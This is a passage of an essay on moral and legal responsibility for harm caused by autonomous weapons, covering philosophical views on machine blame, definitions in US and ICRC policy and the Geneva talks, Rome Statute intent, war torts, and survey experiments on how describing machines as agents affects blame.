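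Christian List, in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), compares intelligent machines to corporations and states, which can also be agents without being human. He applies conditions he and Philip Pettit had developed for groups. To be fit to bear responsibility, an agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge its options in moral terms on the basis of evidence, and have enough control to choose between them. A company might meet these conditions through its board and procedures, and List thinks a machine might meet them too. He argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone else accepts liability.

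Corporations are a problem for Sparrow's fourth premise, because we blame and fine a company even though it cannot feel pain. He could reply that the fine hurts its shareholders and employees, and that a machine has no comparable people who would suffer. A defender of List might answer that we blame the company because of how it made its decision, whether or not the fine hurts anyone. The defender would still need to explain how punishing a guilty machine would differ from repairing it.

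| Author | What blame requires beyond having goals |
|---|---|
| Sparrow | being able to suffer in a way that matters to us |
| Robillard | being able to respond to moral reasons, and to have rights or interests |
| Nyholm | understanding criticism, and being able to defend or change one's conduct |
| Dennett | having beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires |
| List | judging one's options morally, and having control over which one to take |

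The weapon in the valley meets none of these requirements. It can detect that a vehicle does not match its target profile, but it cannot recognize that striking a matching vehicle would be wrong. The imaginary underwater vehicle that stored its goals and information separately would not meet them either, because it could not evaluate whether it should pursue submarines at all.

### Four versions of the ambulance case

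We can now vary whether the weapon has goals of its own and whether the risk to ambulances was foreseeable. In a fanciful version where it has such goals, the weapon must find fuel and spare parts to keep running, and it attacks vehicles partly to salvage both.

| | People could have foreseen the risk | People could not have foreseen it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon has no goals of its own | those who knew or should have known are to blame | nobody is to blame, but the commander and his government must answer for the launch |
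| The weapon has goals of its own | the same people are to blame, and so is the weapon if it meets the further requirements | the weapon is to blame if it meets the further requirements; otherwise nobody is, and the same people must answer for the launch |

The engineers of a weapon that has no goals of its own might know that some ambulances will match its target profile. If they tell nobody, they are to blame. If they tell the defence ministry and an official removes the warning from the manual, the official is to blame. If the warning reaches the commander and he ignores it, he is to blame. More than one of these people may be at fault. Whether a criminal court could convict them is a separate question, since many crimes require intention or knowledge.

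Now suppose the enemy had never used armoured ambulances, and mechanics at a field hospital had converted this one from a troop carrier the previous night. The weapon's designers and users had tested it thoroughly and kept it away from known medical routes. The deaths are then an accident of the kind Robillard describes, and a careful human pilot might have caused them too. The commander should still explain to the families why he launched the weapon, and his government may owe them an apology and compensation.

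A wrongful killing by a weapon that learns is not always an accident. Suppose that after a hundred flights the weapon's target profile has changed so much that delivery vans now match it. Nobody could have predicted this exact change, but the engineers knew that the profile would change in some way and that nobody would check it. They could have frozen the profile or tested it again before each flight. Matthias's argument works only if nobody could have foreseen the danger itself, and not just the exact form it took.

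The salvaging weapon has goals of its own, but if its users know that it attacks vehicles for spare parts, they are like a man who owns a dog he knows is dangerous. The dog's hunger is its own, but that doesn't excuse him for letting it loose near a school. He wouldn't be excused even if the dog became a fully responsible agent. An officer who sends out a soldier he knows is a murderer is to blame for the result, although the soldier chose to kill and is also to blame. Sparrow says that when an agent acts autonomously, we cannot hold anyone else responsible for what it does. The example of the officer suggests that this is false, or at least that we can blame someone else for giving the agent the opportunity.

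The best case for a responsibility gap is a weapon with goals of its own that does something nobody could have foreseen. If the weapon meets the requirements for blame, there is somebody to blame. If not, the case resembles that of James Bulger, whose killers were too young for full responsibility. In one important kind of responsibility gap, as Himmelreich defines it, an agent that can decide and act but cannot bear responsibility does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same would be. By this definition, the deaths in the converted ambulance can leave a gap only if the weapon is an agent. But the commander knew the same things, took the same precautions and owes the families the same explanation whether or not the weapon is an agent.

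Himmelreich notes that, awkwardly, his definition allows animals to create responsibility gaps too, and he doubts whether such gaps are a moral problem in themselves. They should also be rare with weapons. The parents of the boys who killed James Bulger did not arm them or send them out to attack anyone, but an army that builds a machine with its own aims, gives it explosives and releases it over a road can hardly deny that it had reason to expect those aims might get somebody killed.

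## How do the laws of war treat a target that a machine selected?

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, allow attacks only on military targets and require attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These laws already apply to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether such weapons also need their own rules. Before writing any, governments would have to define which weapons the rules cover.

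### Identify, select and engage

The best-known official definition of an autonomous weapon system is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which defines it as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version.

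The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, adopted a definition in 2021 under which autonomous weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Once somebody has activated such a weapon, it strikes when information from its sensors fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

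The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This wording may not be final, because the chair suggested more changes to the defining paragraph on 31 August 2026, according to the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group adopted its final report by consensus four days later, according to a UN transcript.

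All three definitions use the verb "select". In the American directive, selecting a target means identifying a particular target or specific group of targets for engagement. But the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify "potential targets", as long as an operator decides which to attack. A machine can therefore identify a ship without selecting it, and selects it only when that identification determines what the weapon will strike.

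The experts in Geneva argued for a long time about whether the definition should list "identify" separately. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes this as one of the most debated issues of a session in 2025, when the draft had only "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair then put "identify" back. Adding it could narrow the definition, because a weapon would have to identify, select and engage a target to be covered. A government could claim that its torpedo isn't covered because it only steers towards noise and doesn't identify anything.

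"Identify" is better read as referring to a process that sorts what the sensors detect and sometimes gives the wrong result. If it meant "identify correctly", a weapon would stop being autonomous whenever it made a mistake. Yet the weapon in the valley, which classified an ambulance as a troop carrier, is the sort of weapon the experts were worried about.

The directive does not separately define "engage", which means using force, but it defines an "unintended engagement" as force used against people or things that the commanders and operators did not mean to target. It also lists decoys among the causes of "failure", so a missile that follows a flare can have failed even if every part worked as designed. Under both definitions, success depends on what people intended and planned.

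None of this requires the weapon to make a decision as a gunner does. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) says that these weapons select targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". The definitions mostly describe the absence of human intervention after activation. A landmine also meets that condition, and the ICRC has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons whose target profile "represents one or more persons". A profile can represent persons because people wrote it to stand for them. This is derived intentionality, so applying the ban would not require showing that the weapon thinks.

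### Is a homing missile autonomous?

Under the American directive, whether a homing missile counts as autonomous depends on how people use it. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous if the crew rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, can detect only targets an operator has selected. A selected target can be a particular flotilla but not a general class, such as one model of tank. If the crew fired the same missile into a busy sea lane to hit whatever it found, nobody would have selected a target, and the missile would seem to be autonomous.

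Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are close to this boundary. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that software takes control of them for the last 500 metres of the approach. If an operator has already chosen the target vehicle, the directive treats the software as terminal guidance and the drone as semi-autonomous. If the software may switch to another vehicle that matches a profile, the software is selecting the target.

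The ICRC's definition and the Geneva draft give similar results for the ordinary cases, but they differ about simple devices:

| Case | US directive | ICRC definition | Geneva draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeker fired at a chosen bomber | semi-autonomous | not autonomous, because the user chose the target | not autonomous, because the operator chose the target |
| The same missile fired at whatever heat source it finds | apparently autonomous | autonomous | depends on whether following heat is identifying |
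| The weapon in the valley | autonomous | autonomous | autonomous |
| Landmine | the directive does not apply | autonomous in a rudimentary way | depends on whether reacting to pressure is identifying |

The two entries that depend on "identify" raise the question Fodor asked about paramecia and crumpled shirts, whether responding to a simple physical property is enough to represent something. Diplomats can avoid the question by listing the weapons that the treaty does or does not cover. If they leave "identify" undefined, a lawyer may later have to argue about what it means.

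### Accountability cannot move to the machine

In 2019 the states in the convention endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This applies to a weapon's whole life cycle, so it covers designers and testers as well as the commander who launches the weapon. Another is that states should not anthropomorphise these technologies (treat them as though they were human) when making policy.

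The principles are a political commitment, not a treaty. The one about anthropomorphism concerns policymaking, so it does not forbid an engineer to say that a missile is searching, and it does not settle whether the missile has goals. A diplomat could believe that an advanced weapon has beliefs and still think it dangerous to write rules as though the weapon would read them and feel bound by them.

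The two principles are also independent. If officials wrote in a weapons policy that such a weapon "decides" what to strike, they would go against the advice about language but would not transfer any responsibility, because a commander would still have to explain why he launched it. An army could also avoid every human-sounding verb and still let responsibility disappear, for example by dividing the work among so many offices that none of them checked the profile against ambulances.

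Some diplomats think that existing law leaves gaps in accountability. They argue that the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals but not on machines, so new rules may be necessary to cover what machines do, as the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group told reporters in March 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). But the lack of obligations on machines leaves a gap only if the rules for people also fail to cover the case. The law places no obligations on artillery shells either, and nobody thinks that this leaves a gap when a shell kills somebody.

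### Two more years in Geneva

The expert group's work went to a Review Conference of the convention in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The draft that the ICRC had examined in August would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, and testing under realistic conditions. Under the draft, a weapon's unpredictability would therefore be a reason not to use it, whereas Matthias had treated the unpredictability of learning machines as grounds for excusing their users.

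Besides the ban on targeting people, the ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It warns of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The rule would protect the bus but not the ambulance in the valley, because the commander was attacking troop carriers, which are military by nature.

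The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, the Turkish news channel Anews reported. The group may propose a binding protocol but does not have to. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

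Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and told reporters, according to Anews, that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

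Even the agreed passages may change less than they seem to. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood that "control" and "human judgment" in the group's report create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant human control of a weapon. So for now, a prosecutor who wanted to charge someone over the ambulance would have to use crimes that states defined with human attackers in mind.

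### What did the commander mean to attack?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, lists "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians as a war crime. It also lists a more specific crime that fits a case like the ambulance, which is intentionally directing attacks against medical transports and personnel that display a protective emblem such as the red cross. A prosecutor might well prefer the second, because an army's own medics and wounded soldiers are legally protected but are not civilians. Both crimes raise the same problem of intent, so we will assume that the medics and patients were civilians and focus on the first crime, which lawyers have discussed most.

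Article 30 of the statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise. It explains them separately for what a person does, what results, and what the circumstances are:

- a person intends conduct if he means to engage in it;
- he intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events;
- he knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists.

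The commander in the valley meant to launch the weapon, but he did not mean to kill medics. He did not know that the weapon would kill them or that an ambulance was on the road. He therefore lacked the intent and knowledge that the crime requires. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it removes the mental element of the crime.

A commander is not excused merely because he never picked this particular vehicle. Suppose he had loaded a profile of ambulances and sent the weapon to find some. He would not know which ambulance it would hit, but he would have directed an attack against ambulances, just as Quine's Ernest can hunt lions without being after any particular lion. The real commander's defence rests on the description under which he attacked. The weapon homed in on the vehicle on the road, which was an ambulance, but it doesn't follow that he intentionally directed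 an attack against an ambulance. A sniper who shoots a farmer he honestly takes for an enemy soldier has the same defence.

The prosecutor cannot find the missing intention in the weapon either. Its target profile did not describe an ambulance, and storing a profile is not the same as intending to kill anyone. Even if the weapon had beliefs, it would have believed that the vehicle was a troop carrier, so it would have the same defence as the sniper.

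Human crews have made comparable mistakes. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Although people had selected the target, the US military did not treat the attack as a war crime, reasoning that a war crime requires intent and that the crew did not know they were firing at a hospital. It disciplined sixteen service members.

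### A commander who takes the risk

The harder case is a commander who had read that armoured ambulances sometimes used the road, hoped none would come, and launched the weapon anyway. Common-law countries call this recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Many other legal systems have a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, which covers someone who foresees a harmful result as possible and accepts it.

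Marta Bo's "Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap" (2021) examines whether the mental element of the crime of attacking civilians leaves a gap in responsibility. People who use autonomous weapons will seldom intend to kill civilians, but they may knowingly risk it. Whether the law leaves such people unpunished therefore depends heavily on whether the crime covers risk-taking, which lawyers dispute.

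Prosecutors who want to include recklessness can cite the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which refers to attacking civilians "wilfully". In the 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness. Prosecutors can add that Article 30 applies unless another provision says otherwise, so perhaps "intentionally" in the definition of the crime carries the older and wider meaning.

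The opposite view has more support at the International Criminal Court. One panel of its judges accepted *dolus eventualis* in 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, but another rejected it in 2009, and later judgments have done the same. The court's statute also uses "intentionally" rather than "wilfully", and its Article 22 requires judges to interpret an ambiguous definition of a crime in favour of the accused.

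Jens David Ohlin, an American scholar of criminal law, gave a further reason in "Targeting and the Concept of Intent" (2013). The laws of war allow an attack that the attacker expects to kill some civilians, provided the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. If knowingly risking civilians' lives were the same as attacking them, many lawful attacks would look like crimes. Ohlin preferred a separate offence for recklessness, which would also mark it as less serious than deliberate killing. His argument works best for bystanders. The weapon struck the ambulance as its target, and a prosecutor could argue that risking an attack on the wrong target differs from accepting harm to people nearby.

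Article 30 may also cover more than it seems to when an army uses such a weapon many times. Suppose that one in twenty vehicles matching the profile is an ambulance, and that the strikes are independent. A single strike then has a 5 per cent chance of hitting an ambulance. The chance that at least one of fifty strikes will do so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A general who orders fifty strikes, knowing that each has a 5 per cent chance of hitting an ambulance, is close to certain that at least one will, though he need not expect it of any particular strike. If judges treated the campaign as a whole, they might find that he was aware of what would happen in the ordinary course of events. If they considered each strike separately, they would find only a 5 per cent risk in each. The statute does not specify which approach is right. However, judges have inferred from a pattern of careless attacks that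 the attacker meant to hit civilians, and a general who kept ordering strikes after hitting a fifth ambulance would find it hard to prove that he had hoped to avoid them.

A national court might also convict a reckless or grossly negligent officer under other laws, for manslaughter or neglect of duty. These laws differ between countries, and the officer's own government would usually have to bring the case.

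### Why command responsibility fits badly

Command responsibility looks like the obvious solution to the problem. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective command and control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires, and it seems to describe an officer who never asked whether the enemy had armoured ambulances.

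But the article makes the commander responsible for a subordinate's crime, and no subordinate committed one in the valley. The weapon had no intent or knowledge, so the strike lacked the mental element of a crime. Even a weapon with a mind could not count as the subordinate, because the court has jurisdiction only over natural persons. The programmers and the technicians who loaded the profile are natural persons, but they did not know about the ambulance either.

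Judges could not easily treat the weapon as a soldier for this purpose on their own authority, because Article 22 forbids them to extend a crime by analogy. The comparison also doesn't fit the commander's duty to punish a soldier who commits a crime or hand him over to the authorities. A commander can take a weapon out of service, but that is a repair rather than a punishment, and a weapon cannot be tried.

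The doctrine does work when a person misuses the weapon. If a technician secretly loaded a profile of ambulances, he would have committed the crime himself, and a commander who should have known and did nothing would also be responsible. The law would treat both of them the same way if the technician had used a rifle.

### Ohlin's combatant's stance

Soldiers who have to fight the weapon may have a reason to credit it with a mind, though so far the lawyers have had none. In "The Combatant's Stance" (2016), Ohlin argued that the opponents of a sophisticated autonomous weapon may have to interpret it as a rational combatant. They would have to ascribe beliefs and aims to it to make sense of its strategy, much as Dennett recommends with his intentional stance.

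A submarine captain is in this position when he is hunted by the imaginary underwater vehicle that weighs its battery against rival targets. He may reason that the vehicle thinks he is behind the island and will wait at the northern end, so he leaves by the southern one. He doesn't have time to study its program, and he would reason in much the same way about a human opponent. He could predict the simple torpedo using only the rule about its rudder.

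Ohlin argued that a commander can be liable for war crimes committed through an autonomous weapon whether or not the weapon is itself a culpable agent. Criminal law already covers both cases. If the weapon is only a tool, a commander who sends it to kill civilians commits the crime with it, as he would with a rifle. If the weapon were ever a person, the commander would still be liable under the Rome Statute, which covers committing a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

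The captain is also asking a different question from a judge. He wants to know what the vehicle will do next, and ascribing beliefs to it is justified if that keeps his crew alive. A judge has to decide whether someone understood that an act was wrong and could have refrained. Chess players often ascribe plans to a computer without thinking that it could cheat and deserve a ban. The captain also wouldn't owe the vehicle what he owes an enemy sailor. He could blow it up as it drifted past with a flat battery without refusing mercy to anyone.

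Ohlin's argument shows that a weapon's apparent rationality need not protect the person who sent it from criminal liability. That person must still have the mental state that the crime requires, so the argument does not change the legal position of a commander who was only reckless.

### Crootof's war torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in "War Torts" (2016) that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship or destroying a village, without any individual having acted intentionally or recklessly. In such cases, no one can be punished under criminal law. She proposed instead holding the state liable for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war that give rise to state responsibility. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring someone, for which the wrongdoer typically pays compensation.

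Crootof compared the change to the growth of modern tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many people nobody had meant to hurt. A more recent precedent is a 1972 space law convention, which makes a state that launches a satellite liable for damage it does on the ground, even if nobody intended the damage or was at fault. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and received three million.

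Under this approach, the families of the people in the ambulance could have a claim even if the commander, the programmers and the officials had all been careful. They would not need to know whether the weapon chose its target or merely matched it. But Crootof's definition refers to "violations", and lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has violated the laws of war. If he has not, the families would have no claim unless states also accepted liability for such mistakes.

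Some critics think the proposal is unnecessary. Charles Dunlap, a former lawyer in the US Air Force, argued in "Accountability and Autonomous Weapons: Much Ado About Nothing?" (2016) that existing law already provides enough accountability. States are responsible for their armed forces' violations of the laws of war, usually even without criminal intent. But in practice, foreign victims can seldom sue a state over its military operations, and what they receive often depends on the state's goodwill. After Kunduz, the United States offered condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed, without accepting legal liability.

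Another objection is that liability for autonomous weapons alone would give armies a reason to avoid them even when they are safer. Suppose human pilots would wrongly kill twenty people in a campaign and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill ten. A government that had to pay only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons might send the pilots. Making states pay for wrongful deaths whatever weapon caused them would remove that incentive. Crootof herself later argued for compensating civilians for the harms of war much more widely.

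Before Crootof's article appeared, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had argued in "Mind the Gap" (2015) that paying victims without establishing fault would not provide real accountability, since it condemns nobody and may not deter anyone. Crootof could accept much of this, because she meant war torts to exist alongside criminal law. An officer who deliberately attacked civilians would still go to prison. But a government that paid promptly might avoid an inquiry, and the families would then be compensated without learning who had approved a target profile that matched an ambulance.

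## Does calling a machine an agent change whom people blame?

Suppose two newspapers cover the strike in the valley. One reports that the weapon decided to attack an ambulance, and the other reports that the ambulance triggered the weapon. Readers of the first report might blame the weapon more and the commander who launched it less.

The worry that calling a machine an agent shifts blame away from people depends on three claims: that people use intentional words for machines, that they mean the words literally, and that the words reduce the blame placed on humans. Each claim can be true without the next, since a man can say that the lift hates him without believing it, and someone who believes that a weapon makes decisions might still blame the commander as much as ever. Experiments support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is mixed and the evidence for the third is weak.

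### The child in the compound

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) describes three surveys that presented people with a military dilemma. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence (AI) had to decide.

Only 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and only 51 per cent about the drone. Those who did judge the machines applied the same standard to them as to the pilot, and more than 80 per cent said that the agent should launch the missile. But the decision affected blame differently for the pilot than for the machines. Malle and colleagues think this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure that could justify its decision. For example,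 people may accept that superiors' approval of the strike justifies a pilot's decision, but not a drone's.

These comparisons leave out everyone who declined to judge. Suppose we ask a hundred people about the drone, and the 51 who answer give it an average blame rating of 60 out of 100. If the other 49 think it deserves no blame, the average for the whole group is about 31.

The gap between 72 and 51 per cent arose even though the AI and the drone faced the same choice. Perhaps the label "AI" made it seem more appropriate to judge a machine morally. But the two labels also suggest different devices, and what people picture can affect their answers. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz used a dilemma in which four people die unless somebody sacrifices one. People blamed a robot more for doing nothing and a human more for acting. When the researchers varied the picture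 accompanying the description, the results suggested that people had been imagining a mechanical-looking robot.

### Did the robot know?

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 people in the United States about a less dramatic case. Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was described as an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, wanted it and caused it intentionally.

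Blame depended mostly on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame once the other factors were set aside, compared with about 4 per cent for whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot. The kind of agent made no significant overall difference to how wrong the action seemed, or to how far participants agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution or wanted it. Even when Jarvis knew, participants' average agreement that Jarvis wanted the pollution was below the middle of the scale for the man, the company and the robot.

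Strangely, the robot received less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. That is possible, but participants did not rate how much they blamed the farming company that employed the robot, so we cannot tell whether any blame shifted to it. The difference was not significant when the robot did not know about the pollution, and only just significant when it did (*p* = 0.047), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in twenty.

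Stuart and Kneer then tested whether people meant "knew" literally. They showed participants the story again and asked how far they agreed that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information, or was aware. If people were speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or "had information" more for the robot than for the man. Participants showed no significant difference of this kind.

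This is some evidence that people mean such words literally, but it is not conclusive. Half of the versions stated that "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed may have been accepting what they had read. They also did not have to choose between the four statements, so someone who thinks a robot knows things only in the way that a thermostat "knows" the temperature could have agreed with all of them. And since participants treated the company much like the man, they may have been using "knew" in a sense that does not require a single mind.

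People can also hold a machine responsible while regarding it as a tool, as participants did in a study of AI assistants for drivers that Dolan (2023) describes in *Held responsible, yet mere tools*. Either holding the assistant "responsible" meant something less than treating it as a person, or the participants were inconsistent and their ratings are poor evidence of what they believe about machines.

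### The general and the surrendering soldiers

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) tested Sparrow's example of a war crime on 307 people: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

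The table gives the difference between the two versions in standard deviations, which measure how far ratings spread around their average. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Rating | All | US | Japan | Germany | Which version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.04 | no significant difference |
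| Responsibility of the pilot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | human pilot |
| Responsibility of the general | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | machine pilot |
| Average of pilot and general | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | no significant difference |

Participants held the machine less responsible than the human pilot, but still held it responsible. Its average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. Sparrow had written that we typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible robot, but on the whole these participants did not. However, the scale ran from "not responsible at all" to "completely responsible" and had no option for people who thought the question made no sense for a machine. The surveys about the drone suggest there may have been many such people.

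People held the general more responsible when he had sent a machine than when he had sent a man. In the United States and Germany, his rating was clearly above the middle of the scale only in the machine version. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines, but this is right only in the sense that the general who sent EMEX2 received less blame than Woods did for dropping the bomb himself. An officer who wanted to avoid blame, and was deciding whether to send a machine or a man, would compare the general's two ratings, which favor sending the man. By contrast, Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than when they delegated it to a person.

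Participants could give both the pilot and the general the highest blame rating, or both the lowest, so the nearly unchanged average for the two is not enough to conclude that blame shifted from the machine to the general. Each participant also judged only one pilot. The published version of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* recommends repeating the experiment with people who judge both pilots, since seeing both tends to reduce bias.

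The experiment does not show what effect the words "taking its own decisions" had, because everyone who read about the machine read those words. Testing this would require a third group who read that the same aircraft had released its bomb because the column matched a stored profile. If this group blamed the general more than the second group did, the talk of decisions would have reduced the blame placed on him.

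### Changing the verb

There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the wording of a story about a weapon. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI, asked people whether machines should ever be allowed to make decisions about life and death without human control. It measured moral opposition to such weapons, not blame, and someone can oppose them without thinking that a machine literally decides anything.

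The most closely related experiments concern accidents, medical advice and other uses of AI. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe an earlier experiment about a fire at a dinner table. Some participants read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Those who read the first sentence blamed her more and held her liable for more of the damage. Another team repeated the experiment in 2022 and got the same result. So wording can change how much people blame a human being, even when both versions make it clear that she caused the accident.

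Petersen and Almor then tried something similar with a chatbot called Dr. A.I., which recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several patients go to hospital and one person dies. In one version of the story, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", and "made an error". In the other, a company had designed it to give advice based on the company's data, and the chatbot generated a dangerous recommendation. The participants were 122 students at the University of South Carolina, who rated how responsible the chatbot, the company and the patients were from 1 to 100.

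On average, the wording made almost no difference. The chatbot scored 49.9 when the story described it as an agent and 49.1 when it described it as an instrument. The company scored 72.1 when the chatbot was an agent and 69.3 when it was an instrument, so it received slightly more blame under the wording that was expected to reduce it. Petersen and Almor reply that these averages are misleading because many ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Their statistical model also accounted for each student's experience with AI. In this model, describing the chatbot as an agent raised its responsibility ratings among students with little experience (*p* = 0.032) and lowered the company's ratings overall (*p* = 0.036).

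This is weak evidence that calling a machine an agent shifts blame away from people. With groups of 57 and 65, a simple comparison of averages has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation. The differences were about 0.02 for the chatbot and 0.12 for the company, so the study could easily have missed a small real effect in either direction. The two versions also differed in more than grammar, because only one called the recommendation an error. Readers might blame a chatbot more for an error than for a recommendation, whatever the verb.

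In a dissertation, Petersen (2025) reports further experiments in which describing AI systems as agents made them seem more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. Eye-tracking showed that these descriptions also made it easier to read sentences that paired an AI with a verb normally used for living things. Petersen thinks the risk is greatest for readers who already tend to see machines as human, although in the experiment with Dr. A.I., a questionnaire about that tendency did not help predict the ratings. Results with robots also vary. Factory workers found a robot more humanlike when a text called it Paul and said that it waited patiently during their lunch break, but a later study did not find this effect in technology students.

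Another experiment suggests that describing an AI system with mental verbs can lead people to keep holding it responsible even after they consider the humans involved. In *Mindful Explanations*, Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 199 participants a story about an AI system that caused harm. Some read an explanation of the system that used mental verbs, some read one that did not, and some read no explanation. Those who had read the mental verbs were more likely to rate the system as aware of the harm. After participants considered the role of the system's human experts, the other two groups held the system less responsible, but those who had read the mental verbs continued to hold it responsible.

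If this holds for weapons, an inquiry that wrote "the weapon decided to attack" could not undo the effect of that phrase just by mentioning the engineers a few pages later. But the finding is about how responsible the machine seemed, and people can blame a machine more without blaming its makers less, just as they can blame both a burglar and the guard who left the door open.

Hindennach and colleagues also examined the language of 3,533 research articles on explaining AI systems. The articles describe these systems with verbs such as "learn" and "predict", which Hindennach's team counts as metaphorical, but also "consider" and "make decisions", which suggest awareness or agency. Experts therefore talk about machines this way too, and their usage is no better evidence than the public's that the words are literally true.

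### What a report can and cannot change

The wording experiments cannot show that machines have goals, because the machine is the same in both versions of the story. If readers credit it with more awareness in one version, the difference comes from the verb. Larger samples would not help, because even universal agreement that a heat-seeking missile wants to destroy aircraft would not stop it from turning towards a flare.

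Stuart and Kneer accept that popular opinion does not settle whether machines deserve blame, but they point out that blame is a social practice. If most people came to blame machines, the practice could eventually acquire moral and legal significance. This is plausible for some kinds of responsibility. A legislature could make machines liable for damages, as it has done with companies, although such a law could not give a missile desires.

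People who write rules and reports still have reason to choose their words carefully. Kneer and Christen discuss the philosopher John Danaher's warning that makers and users of robots could exploit people's readiness to blame the machine. A ministry that wanted to protect its officers might try saying that the weapon had "chosen" the ambulance. The evidence that this would work is weak, but an honest investigator would lose very little by avoiding the word. The Geneva principle against anthropomorphising weapons is sensible for the same reason.

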